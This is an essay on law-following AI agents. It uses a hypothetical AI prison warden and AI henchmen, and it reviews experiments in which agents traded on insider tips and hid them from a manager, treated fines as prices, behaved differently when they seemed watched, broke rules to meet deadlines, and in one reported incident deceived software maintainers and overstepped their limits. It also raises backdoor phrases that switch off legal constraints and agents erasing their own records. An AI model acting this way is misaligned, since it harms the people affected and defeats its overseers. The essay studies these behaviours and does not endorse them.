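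Predictable conduct does not always benefit the people who can predict it. A car that never yielded would be perfectly predictable, but a pedestrian at a crossing would wait for it every time. She would gain no more from it than from a taxi that yields 99 per cent of the time.

Road workers in California have a worse version of this problem. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), three of them had driven into the same closure near Burlingame. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 taxis in June after similar incidents in the spring. Anyone who had followed the story could have predicted more incidents, but road workers couldn't use that prediction to avoid the danger,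 because their job requires them to be on the freeway.

The benefit of predictability depends on what the cars predictably do. Traffic law mostly requires conduct that accommodates other people's plans. A fleet that obeyed worse rules just as reliably would benefit those people less or even harm them.

### How strictly the taxis should obey

The usefulness of reliability may not mean that driverless taxis should follow every traffic rule without exception. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and give traffic laws as their example. The workshop was about AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means. Its participants discussed the worry that automated monitoring could lead to strict enforcement of rules that authorities rarely enforce, in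 ways that legislators never intended. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that law-following agents should probably not obey perfectly, at least for many laws.

Some of what people dislike about perfect enforcement doesn't apply to a driverless taxi. A woman fined for driving two miles per hour over the limit may resent the constant surveillance and the lack of any allowance for an ordinary lapse. A taxi that never exceeds the limit feels no such resentment and hasn't been punished.

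Passengers may have good reason to complain about a driverless taxi that always obeys the law. Suppose a man on crutches wants to get out at a hospital entrance where stopping is illegal. A human taxi driver would probably pull over for thirty seconds, and a sensible police officer would allow it. If the legislators who wrote the rule expected people to use this kind of judgment, a taxi that drops the man at the far end of the street applies the rule more strictly than they intended. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the related question of whether a law-following agent should follow a law's text or its purpose.

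Waymo's trouble with school buses shows the risk of giving the software too much latitude. Keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible aim, and a human driver would usually know when it mattered less than waiting for the children. The software got this wrong many times, in more than one city. Waymo's remedy was to stop the cars from prioritizing keeping out of the way over staying still for a bus showing its stop signals.

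The pedestrian example suggests that strictness matters most when someone trusts her life to a car obeying the law, because even rare exceptions can make the rule useless to her. An occasional exception to the rule against stopping outside the hospital does little harm, because hardly anyone's plans depend on a 99.95 per cent chance that no taxi will stop there.

Human drivers make exceptions to traffic law one at a time, and the police and courts can judge each one afterwards. A fleet's developer decides on them in advance, and Tesla left part of the choice to a setting that only the owner could see. Other people cannot plan around exceptions they don't know about. If a legislature wants taxis to be able to stop briefly at hospital entrances, it can write that into the rule, and a cyclist coming up behind will know to expect it.

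## A prison AI ordered to withhold medicine: the law-following AI proposal

A prisoner in an American state prison needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden wants to make an example of him and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner tries to reach his lawyer, who could ask a court for an emergency order, but she can't call back until the next day, after the damage has happened.

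O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) invented this case in *Law-Following AI*. They then replaced the warden with an AI agent that runs the prison by sending orders to the staff and deceives the pharmacist in the same way. They argue that the law should keep such an agent out of a job like this unless its developers have designed it to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means.

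A driverless taxi is in the position of a subject, but an AI warden does an official's work, and this matters for Fuller.

### What the prisoner can do about it

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans cruel and unusual punishments, and prison officials violate it if they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that the prisoner cannot sue the state itself, because some states have very strong immunity. He can still sue the human warden under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. States usually pay these damages for their officials, so the prisoner will probably receive some money.

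If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner cannot sue it under Section 1983, which applies only to a "person". The state has no damages to pay on the AI's behalf, since the AI owes none. The pharmacist is not liable either, because she believed the note. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the prisoner has no remedy, and the two cases differ only in that a machine has replaced an official.

The example leaves out whoever put the AI in charge. The prisoner might have a claim against that person for knowing that the system was likely to do something like this, but such knowledge would be much harder to prove than a forgery. A legislature could also provide the missing remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, for instance, that Congress could let people sue the federal government when its AI agents harm them by acting lawlessly. The missing remedy alone is therefore a weak reason to change how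 developers build AI agents. A stronger reason is that damages would not restore the prisoner's sight.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not work through a version in which the AI warden follows the law, or in which someone orders it to break the law. To add both, suppose the head of the state's prison department hears about the insult and orders the warden to stop the medicine. A human warden might refuse because he knows the law or fears a lawsuit. If he obeyed, the pharmacist might still ring the doctor. An AI agent that is loyal to the department head and indifferent to the law would obey if it expected him to get away with it. It might forge the note without telling him, so that he could truthfully deny knowing about it, and then erase its own record of the order. A law-following AI would refuse, and the prisoner would get his evening dose.

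| | Human warden | AI warden indifferent to the law | Law-following AI warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the order | May refuse | Obeys if the department head is likely to benefit | Refuses, if the design works |
| Can the prisoner sue the state? | No | No | No |
| Can he sue the warden? | Yes, if the warden obeys | No | No, even if it obeys by mistake |
| Can he sue the department head? | Yes, if he can prove the order | Yes, but the evidence may have gone | Yes, if it obeys by mistake and he can prove the order |

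The law-following design gives the prisoner no new remedy. If the AI misreads the law and stops the medicine on its own initiative, he is as badly off as with the lawless version. The design protects him only by making it less likely that his medicine is unlawfully withheld, so its value to him depends on how reliably AI agents refuse illegal orders, which researchers must test by experiment.

### AI henchmen and law-following agents

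O'Keefe and colleagues call the lawless version an AI henchman. It acts loyally for its principal and treats the law only as a source of risk. They compare it to a drug smuggler who drives very carefully because a speeding ticket could lead the police to the drugs. But the henchman breaks the law when doing so would benefit its principal overall.

An AI henchman would in some ways be a better accomplice than a person, because it would not betray its principal for a lighter sentence or act on impulse, and its principal might be able to wipe its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a healthy market for such agents unless the law discourages it. Few customers would want their agent to seriously hurt anyone, but many might not mind if it broke minor laws for them.

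A law-following AI is loyal too, but only within the law. The same limit already applies to human employees, who have no duty to carry out an illegal instruction and are personally liable if they do. The law also requires companies, an older kind of artificial actor, to obey it. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their duties to the company.

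O'Keefe and colleagues propose AI agents that find the relevant law, read it and check their plans against it, much as the car-hire agent looked up the section on foreign licences. They think language models have removed the need for programmers to translate each rule into code first, which legal scholars used to assume was necessary. They care most about the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and the basic law of torts (wrongs for which people can sue), and they accept that an agent may sometimes have to take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

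They think the case is strongest for agents that work for governments. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress could withhold funding for AI agents in sensitive government work until the government shows, by a specified test, that they are law-following. The two have no firm view on whether private individuals should be free to use AI henchmen, because the police and the courts can deal with many private wrongs afterwards. Such remedies are a much weaker safeguard against a government, which has legal immunities. Participants in the 2025 workshop on the proposal disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies. But O'Keefe and colleagues note in their report on the workshop that few participants doubted that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

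There is also a political argument for law-following AI. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI henchmen did their jobs, he would not have to persuade anyone. Law-following agents would restore some of the protection that refusal provides, but it would be more fragile. Human officials refuse for many different reasons, which a tyrant has to overcome separately, whereas thousands of AI officials might share one design. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the possibility of a hidden backdoor, such as a secret phrase that turns off the legal constraints. Anyone who knew the phrase could corrupt the AI officials in every prison in the state at once.

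### The bad man and the internal point of view

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know what the law is to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man does not care about right and wrong, only about what will happen to him if he breaks a rule. On a common reading, he obeys only when the likely penalty outweighs the gain. O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI henchman treats the law in much the same way, except that it weighs penalties for its principal. They also mention a kinder reading, on which the bad man at least pays his fines. On that reading, the henchman is worse, because it would try to prevent anyone from collecting the fine.

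Their alternative comes from Hart's idea of the internal point of view. Someone who takes this view accepts a rule as a standard for guiding and judging conduct, whether or not she thinks the rule is morally good. A chess player can accept the castling rule in this way and still wish it were different. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether an AI system could hold this attitude. They reply that developers can design an agent to act like someone who holds it, whatever mental states the agent has, if any.

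An agent can decide whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would rule. This idea also goes back to Holmes's lecture, but it does not make the law-following AI another bad man, because the two kinds of warden would predict different things. The henchman would predict whether the department head is likely to suffer for stopping the medicine, taking into account that the prisoner's lawyer is unavailable until tomorrow and that a jury may not believe the prisoner. The law-following AI would predict what a court would decide if it heard the true facts. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it consider the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these would make the act legal.

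This distinction is useful because developers can test for it without first deciding whether machines have minds. They could tell the agent that no court will ever hear of the case and see whether its answer changes. The method doesn't cover everything, however, because many rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to come before a court, so an AI official would sometimes have to interpret the law for itself.

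Imitating the internal point of view also takes more than refusing illegal orders, because people who accept a rule use it to judge others as well as themselves. An AI warden that did the same would recognise that a guard who pocketed the pills had broken the rule, and would report him, while a system that only screened its own orders would let him continue.

Even a perfect imitation would not give the AI warden's conduct much moral worth. If the AI refuses the order because the Constitution forbids it, it deserves at most the little credit that the tenant deserves for carrying his bicycle upstairs because of the fire code. If it only behaves as though it had that reason, it may not deserve even that much.

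### Preventing harm before judging guilt

Many legal rules, including the one that protects the prisoner, depend on what someone was thinking. An official violates that rule only by being deliberately indifferent, so a pharmacist who forgets a dose usually doesn't violate it. A sceptic could therefore argue that an AI warden without a mind cannot violate the rule, even if it blinds many people.

O'Keefe and colleagues have several replies. An intention may be largely a disposition to pursue an end and avoid whatever would frustrate it, and a machine could have that without feelings. Courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence could include its instructions, the reasoning it writes out before acting and, eventually, what researchers find by examining its internal workings. Alternatively, a legislature could write a version of the rule for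 AI agents that omits the mental element. The agent would violate it by doing the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. The AI warden had the prescription on file and could work out what would happen if the doses stopped, so it would violate such a rule.

Their example is a crime of making false statements to obtain property. They write that, in public policy, we should care more about whether AI agents make harmful false statements than about whether the agents are morally culpable. They say much the same about mental states in general, arguing that policy should aim to protect life, liberty and the rule of law and need not establish what is happening inside the machine.

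This claim is about value for those affected, and it is convincing because the prisoner's eyesight depends on the medicine, not on the warden's motives. But it doesn't support the idea that the warden deserves credit. If we can decide whether an AI agent broke a rule without asking why it acted, then we can't infer from a perfect record of compliance why it complied. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They recommend a way of building safer officials that would work equally well if those officials deserved no praise.

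### Why law and not the developer's values

Developers could make an AI warden refuse the order by training it to avoid cruelty, without any reference to law. Researchers call this value alignment when the developer builds in ethical limits that the user cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it should be the main approach, because it lets a few companies decide which values everyone's AI agents have. They cite Google's Gemini image generator, which Google had tuned to show a wider range of people and which produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 in early 2024. Many critics saw this as a sign that the company was imposing its employees' politics on its users.

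O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, the law is more legitimate than any other single source of values. Elected representatives make it, the American Constitution requires broad agreement before a bill can pass, and independent courts protect basic rights. The authors think developers should look first to the law when an AI agent needs limits beyond its principal's wishes, though they do not want to stop agents from reasoning about morality.

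Democratic legitimacy differs from Fuller's legality because it depends on who makes the rules, whereas Fuller's principles concern how people make and apply them. King Rex could have published a clear, stable code and applied it faithfully without holding an election, and an elected parliament could impose a retroactive tax. An AI tax inspector that collected the tax would be obeying a democratic decision while helping to violate Fuller's principles.

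The prison case also shows how indirect the democratic element can be. The Supreme Court's appointed judges established the rule about medical needs in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) by interpreting an eighteenth-century text. The prisoner probably cannot vote, since most American states do not let people vote from prison. Democratic legitimacy is therefore a poor explanation of what the state owes him, though it may be a good reason for a software company to defer to the law.

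O'Keefe and colleagues give another argument for using law that is closer to Fuller. People broadly agree on where to find the law, legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. Several of Fuller's principles call for something similar. But O'Keefe and colleagues value these features here mainly because they make law a better specification for a machine, which is closer to the reading of Fuller that treats legality as a condition of efficacy.

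A machine does not acquire either kind of value just by obeying the law. The council's barrier across the road would deserve no more credit if the residents had voted for it.

### Legal duties for something that is not a person

A problem with the proposal is that American law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so they have no legal duties to follow. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, who made the proposal, concede that telling AI agents to follow the law is at present a bit like saying that "cows should follow the law".

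O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares two solutions. On what he calls the fictive approach, "the AI broke the law" is shorthand for saying that a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Similarly, prosecutors may be unable to charge the King of England, but people still discuss whether something he did would have been a crime without his immunity. On the actual approach, the law would impose duties on AI agents themselves, making them what O'Keefe and colleagues call "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights.

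O'Keefe prefers actual duties, at least in some cases, mainly because AI agents may soon do things that no human could, such as copying themselves, dealing with hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memories. If forty copies of one AI warden ran forty prisons, one copy might have read the prisoner's medical file while another sent the order to stop the medicine. A jury would then struggle to say whether a human who did "the same thing" would have known about the danger.

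The fictive approach also cannot handle laws that apply only to AI. A legislature might require AI wardens to log their orders in a record they cannot alter. A human could not break that law, so it would be useless to ask whether a human in the AI's position would have broken it.

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and some scholars want to hold the users of AI agents liable in the same way. O'Keefe adds that this liability applies only if the employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one unless it has a duty to violate. Giving AI agents actual duties would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help the prisoner if his state remained immune.

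Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They think developers could either wait for the law to change or build an agent to comply with the rules that would apply if it were human, whether or not those rules apply to it.

Without a legal duty of its own, the AI warden merely conforms to a rule that the lawgiver addressed to someone else, like a visitor who follows the dress code of a club he hasn't joined. With a duty, it would at least have a rule of its own to obey, but a statute cannot give it the ability to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues think that AI agents are suitable for legal duties because they can read laws, reason about them and change their behaviour. They write that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its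 blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. That seems right, though few people would admire the knife for complying.

Imposing duties without granting rights is uncomfortable. O'Keefe and colleagues mention slavery, under which the law did this to people, for completeness and firmly reject it as a model. At the workshop, several participants doubted that the arrangement could work even for machines. To decide fairly whether an AI warden had violated a duty, a court might have to give it a lawyer, a right to appeal and the use of legal defences. O'Keefe and colleagues agree, but they still think AI agents could have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

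Having duties without rights also weakens the argument from reciprocity, because the agent has received nothing it could return. A right of appeal would not necessarily change this. We might give the AI warden that right only because appeals correct mistakes, in which case it would exist to benefit prisoners and taxpayers rather than the AI.

### When the machine is the official

When the AI warden refuses the order and the pharmacist hands over the pills, the state treats the prisoner as its law permits. The refusal is an instance of legality because it meets Fuller's eighth principle, congruence, which requires the state's actions to match its law.

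The taxi's compliance with the law is not part of the government's own legality. If a taxi fails to yield to a pedestrian, it harms her and makes the published rule less useful, but the government has not departed from its own law, provided that the police and the courts respond as the law requires. If wardens ignore the Eighth Amendment, however, the government falls short of legality even if every prisoner behaves perfectly.

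This improves the argument from contribution. Rain only causes the harvest, but the AI warden's decision is itself part of governing by law, so it shares in the value of legality more directly than anything the taxi does.

Even if the decision is part of legality and not merely a cause of it, it doesn't follow that the decision has moral worth. A simple program that calculates pensions exactly as the statute prescribes is also part of legality, because it satisfies the principle of congruence, but it deserves no moral credit for its correct payments.

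A human pharmacist might suspect that the note is a forgery and refuse to stop the medicine, even though the warden could make her life miserable. She would deserve credit because of her reason for refusing, and the risk she took would be evidence of how much she cared. The AI warden has no career to lose and may have no comparable reason for refusing.

The credit for the AI's refusal could belong to people instead. Legislators required the department to use a law-following system, officials turned down a cheaper one, and engineers spent months testing it with illegal orders. Robillard gave a similar answer about autonomous weapons, which was weakest when the designers could not have foreseen the machine's decision. It works better here because the engineers, though they had never heard of this prisoner, designed the system to refuse illegal orders to harm prisoners, including orders like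 this one. If they and the legislators did so because they cared about what happens to people in prison, there are good reasons behind the refusal. If the department adopted the system only to reduce its legal bills, it acted out of self-interest, like Kant's shopkeeper.

If the department accepts praise when its system refuses an illegal order, it must also accept blame for the system's mistakes. Participants at the workshop repeatedly worried that treating AI agents as legal actors would divert attention from their developers. O'Keefe and colleagues had argued that it instead makes developers and users more clearly responsible for the conduct of the new kind of actor they are creating and directing. They may be right, but a department head whose system blinded someone would be strongly tempted to blame the AI warden for misreading the case law.

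Fuller's remarks about dignity raise a further question. If legality is valuable because it respects people as responsible agents, can a machine show a prisoner that respect? Fuller thought officials depart from the announced rules for many reasons, including bribery, prejudice, indifference, misinterpretation and the desire for personal power (p. 81). A well-designed AI warden might be immune to bribes and have no ambitions, but it could still misinterpret the law and might have absorbed prejudices from its training data.

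One could say that the respect lies in the whole arrangement. The government announces limits on what it may do to prisoners and then keeps to them, whether it acts through a clerk or a computer. That seems enough for congruence. But treating someone as a responsible agent also involves answering to him when things go wrong, and the AI warden can only produce an explanation. Someone in the department still has to hear the prisoner's complaint and accept responsibility for the decision.

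Hart's theory suggests a limit on how many officials machines could replace. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that a legal system can exist even if ordinary people obey it from fear or habit, as long as its officials accept its basic rules as shared standards, an attitude he called the internal point of view. If AI systems that only imitate this attitude held most public offices, the acceptance would have to come from the few remaining human judges, legislators and administrators. Courts and prisons might run as before, but whether the country was still governed by law would depend on those few people.

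### Law as a lower bound

Kolt and colleagues do not present compliance with the law as a complete standard for AI systems. They call legal alignment a "critical lower bound", which is important in itself and which other approaches to safe and ethical AI can build on. They also say that it cannot replace laws that regulate the companies. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that law-following AIs would not be "angels", since many immoral acts are legal and the law sometimes requires people to do something wrong. (Where the laws themselves are wicked, obedience may not guarantee even a minimum of decency.)

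The law sets a fairly low minimum in the prison case. The Eighth Amendment forbids officials to be deliberately indifferent to serious medical needs. An AI warden could comply by supplying the medicine every day, yet refuse to tell a frightened prisoner whether his sight was likely to recover. A warden that merely obeys the law would also have no reason to let him ring his family unless the law required it. Most decent officials would do more than this and would not think of it as generosity.

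Some participants at the workshop proposed a more demanding standard based on the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interests. They suggested that an AI system could owe such duties to many different people, possibly including the general public, and would have to balance those duties against one another. An AI warden with such a duty to the prisoner would have to do more than check whether each order was legal. It might ask the doctor about a drug with fewer side effects, or notice that the prisoner could no longer read his letters and find someone to read them to him.

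Such a warden would probably be better for the prisoner, and it would look much more like someone who cares about him. But it would have to decide how to weigh his comfort against the guards' time and the prison's budget, and the law often leaves such questions open. The more of these questions the AI warden settles itself, the less its developers can claim that its values come from democratically made law.

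## A trading agent with an insider tip: testing why AI systems obey

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in charge of a simulated share portfolio. GPT-4 played Alpha, a trading agent at an invented firm called WhiteStone, whose manager, Amy, wanted better results. Then a colleague called Sally told it about an unannounced merger. Buying shares before the announcement would bring a quick profit, but it would be illegal insider trading.

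In the experiment's best-known runs, GPT-4 bought the shares and then hid the tip from Amy when it reported the trade, though nobody had told it to lie. The researchers also varied its instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading, and this substantially changed how likely it was to make the trade. But even strong prohibitions reduced the deception without eliminating it, as Okamoto, Erol and Erol note in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026).

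GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still use the scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026), for example, measures how often newer agents buy shares in the same invented company after getting the same tip.

An agent that trades on the tip isn't following the law. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the agent might be obeying the law or only conforming to it for some other reason.

### What the lie to Amy shows

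Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against reading too much into the 2023 result. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system will trade on the tip and deny doing so, although nothing in it aims to mislead anybody. GPT-4 is much more complex than this, but the experiment allowed some randomness in its replies, and the researchers had given it its role and a reason to seek profit.

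Shkolnikov repeated part of the experiment with Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, two recent models that anyone can download. Each had to say whether it had received inside information before the announcement. Both leaned more towards a false "no" when Amy did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Random answers would not vary with what Amy knew, so this is some evidence that the models' answers depended on whether they could mislead her. When the question was framed negatively, the difference was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

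Telling the models to maximise returns also made them more inclined to hide the tip. This happened even when hiding it would lose the money, so they were not simply weighing profit against honesty. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent has the motive that would explain the same conduct in a person.

### How often agents comply

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on less dramatic laws. It gave seven models innocent-looking office tasks that they could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under European rules on data protection, consumer protection and four other areas. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully 55.3 per cent of the time, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, 38.1 per cent. These figures are rough, because in one category the agents used the necessary tool in only about 30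 per cent of trials and the researchers had to discard the rest.

Lichkovski and colleagues also gave Gemini the text of the relevant legislation and told it to comply, but this made a negligible difference. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes agents will obey the law once they can read it.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) came closer to isolating the influence of law. The researchers asked agents to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and slide decks from a pool of 200 photographs. Half were from the US National Park Service and free for anyone to use, and half were copyrighted photographs from a commercial library. The researchers matched the photographs for subject and quality, so the only reliable way for an agent to tell which were copyrighted was to open the copyright notice attached to each file.

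When the request did not mention copyright, the 11 models chose a protected photograph in roughly 38 to 50 per cent of runs. An agent that picked at random would do so about half the time, so the law had little influence on most of them. A reminder to respect intellectual property reduced the rate to between 10 and 25 per cent. Without the reminder, people with no legal training chose a protected photograph 36 per cent of the time, about as often as the better models. With the reminder, they chose none in two of the three tasks and did so 6.6 per cent of the time in the other.

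Hui and colleagues then examined 100 of the agents' violations. In about 45 of them, the agent had never opened the copyright notice, and it could not obey a restriction it didn't know about. In about 25, the agent had read the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that the user had already paid for everything in the folder. Many of the violations therefore began with a failure to inquire. Kolt and colleagues suggest that evaluators should check whether agents inquire into the legality of an action before taking it, as well as whether they act lawfully.

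Okamoto and colleagues looked more directly at why agents comply. They had 12 models play an office assistant choosing a toner supplier. A state environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the suppliers with the necessary certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others and delivered more slowly. When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" a certified supplier and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time.

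The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine would be $2,400. Given the small chance of an audit, the expected fine was less than the extra cost of most certified purchases. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent when the fine was large and an audit likely, so Gemini was treating the fine as a price, much as Holmes's bad man would.

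Deadlines lowered compliance even more. When the instructions described the regulation without saying it was compulsory, mentioned the small fine and added that the purchase was urgent, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. An order to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user wanted, fully restored compliance in only one model. Unlike the trading agent in 2023, these agents were mostly open about what they were doing. In 96 per cent of more than 6,700 violations, they mentioned the regulation they went on to break.

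People also give way under pressure. *HireWatch* (2026) tested 18 models and a group of human resources professionals on American employment law. The professionals' average rate of non-compliance rose from 1.2 per cent to 11.6 per cent under pressure from a company policy memo, and a strong instruction to follow the law brought it down to 1.9 per cent. The most vulnerable models gave way more than the professionals did. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found that agents under pressure often continued to complete their tasks while their compliance with the required procedures fell sharply, so an employer who checked only the finished work would think the agents were doing well.

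### Changing only the law

A high compliance rate alone would not show that an agent complies because the law requires it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites a study in which most of eight models refused more than 90 per cent of 322 requests for help in violating the laws of war. But attacking civilians is terrible as well as illegal, so the models could have refused without any regard for the law.

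Asking an agent for its reasons doesn't settle the matter either, because the reasons it gives may have played no part in its refusal. Shkolnikov told his models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, but when he then asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten, so they could not have been reporting an earlier choice.

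A better test changes only the law. For the man with the bicycle, that would mean repealing the fire code. For the trading agent, researchers could write two versions of an invented country's law, one with a statute that forbids anyone to trade on news of an unannounced merger and one in which the legislature has repealed that statute. Sally's tip, Amy's demands and the possible profit stay the same. So does the harm, because whoever sells shares to the agent misses the same rise in price.

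The refusal rates in this illustration are invented, and each comes from 200 runs.

| | Illegal and harmful | Legal but harmful | Illegal but harmless | Legal and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 96% | 94% | 5% | 3% |
| Agent B | 96% | 20% | 95% | 3% |
| Agent C | 96% | 94% | 93% | 3% |

If researchers ran only the illegal version, they could not tell agents A and B apart. When the trade becomes legal but remains harmful, A still refuses 94 per cent of the time, while B's refusal rate falls to 20 per cent. This suggests that A is responding to the harm and B to the law.

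Small gaps can arise by chance. If *r* and *s* are the refusal rates in the two versions and *n* is the number of runs in each, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is approximately:

1.96 × √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*]

For A the difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4, so the law may have had no effect. For B the difference is 76 points, with a margin of error of about 6.

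Researchers also need illegal trades that harm nobody, like running a stop sign on an empty road, to tell agent A from agent C. C responds to both law and harm, so it refuses a legal but harmful trade as often as A does. Suppose the statute also bars the firm from buying the shares for a full day after the companies announce the merger. Eight hours after the announcement, when the news is on every front page, the agent has a chance to buy. A buys because nobody will suffer, while C waits. In the last column there is no waiting period, and all three agents should buy. An agent that refused there too might be refusing everything. Hernandez Delgado similarly wants any benchmark of legal compliance to count how often a system refuses lawful requests.

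B's pattern could still have other explanations. B may be avoiding a penalty, so researchers should vary the fine and the chance of an audit, as Okamoto and colleagues did. B may also be reacting to a word. When users in *Copyright-Bench* told agents not to worry about licences, all seven proprietary models chose protected pictures less often than when nobody mentioned licences. Hui and colleagues suggest that the mention of copyright may itself have made the models more careful. Researchers could therefore reword the statute to impose the same ban without words like "illegal". They could also replace it with a note from the office manager, since an agent that follows any instruction it finds is not responding to law in particular. If these tests rule out the other explanations, the best explanation is obedience, meaning that B refuses because the law requires it to.

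Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, varied whether a rule deserved to be followed. They asked 18 configurations of current models for help in evading rules that were, for example, absurd or imposed by someone without authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests, even though they engaged with the reason against the rule in more than half of all cases. This looks more like deference to rules than concern about harm. But many of the rules came from landlords, clubs and employers, so the result is weak evidence of any special regard for law. Some models may also refuse whatever resembles wrongdoing.

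Tests of this kind could show that an agent has a stable disposition to follow the law, and that it responds to the law and not merely to the size of the fine. That would be very useful to a regulator, but it would not show that the agent's obedience has moral worth. If an act has moral worth only when the agent responds to what makes it right, then A looks more promising than B, because the harm to the seller is a large part of what is wrong with the trade. Yet A might refuse because training made it averse to anything that resembles a confidential tip, without any concern for the seller. Researchers could test for such an aversion by changing the scenario further, but even a reliable response to harm would not settle whether the agent cares about anyone.

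### Whether the agent thinks anyone is watching

Unlike the driver on the empty road, who can see that there is no camera, an agent in an experiment may have reason to suspect that it is being watched. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI systems can sometimes recognise safety tests. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment on 25 models, five of which responded differently to harmful requests depending on whether they appeared to be under evaluation or in ordinary use. She worries that law-following AI could turn out to be "performative compliance", in which agents behave lawfully only while they think someone is checking.

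Okamoto and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by placing their purchasing assistant in an ordinary-looking office chat. Researchers can also vary the agent's beliefs directly. Suppose that in half the runs they tell agent B that compliance staff read every trade, and in the other half they tell it that nobody will ever read the records. These numbers are again invented.

| What B believes | Refuses when illegal | Refuses when legal but harmful | Difference |
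|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is watching | 96% | 20% | 76 points |
| Nobody is watching: steady result | 95% | 21% | 74 points |
| Nobody is watching: performative result | 40% | 19% | 21 points |

The steady result means that the law influences B almost as much when B thinks nobody is watching, while the performative result means that most of that influence depends on B thinking it is watched. Researchers need the legal version here too, because an agent might take more risks on every trade when it thinks it is unobserved. If its refusals fell by the same amount whether or not the trade was legal, it would have become less cautious in general without becoming less sensitive to the law.

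But an agent may not believe what it is told. A message saying that nobody will ever read the records would be strange in an office and might make the agent suspect a test. If B thought it was being tested in every run, it would produce the steady result however badly it behaved elsewhere. This is a good reason to also study systems in real use, as Kolt and colleagues advise, where researchers have less control but agents have less reason to behave well for show.

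An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out what an agent believed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running cybersecurity exercises in which agents had internet access and some of the usual safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

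AISI thinks the agents did these things to complete the exercise. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led them to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but agents sometimes went beyond the rules even when they had what they needed. Nobody had specifically forbidden them to deceive outsiders. AISI says it was not previously clear that trained models needed such an instruction. An agent that followed the law of its own accord should not need one for serious wrongs.

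AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. If an agent thought the people were part of the exercise, we can infer less from its conduct about its regard for law. The incident is also poor evidence of how often agents would behave like this elsewhere, because it involved few cases and unusual conditions.

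### The letter of the law and its purpose

An agent could pass all of these tests and still defeat the purpose of the law. Suppose the invented country's statute forbids anyone with inside information from buying shares in the merging companies. An agent could refuse that trade every time and instead buy stock in a small supplier whose share price will jump when the merger becomes public. It would still be using the tip to profit at other investors' expense.

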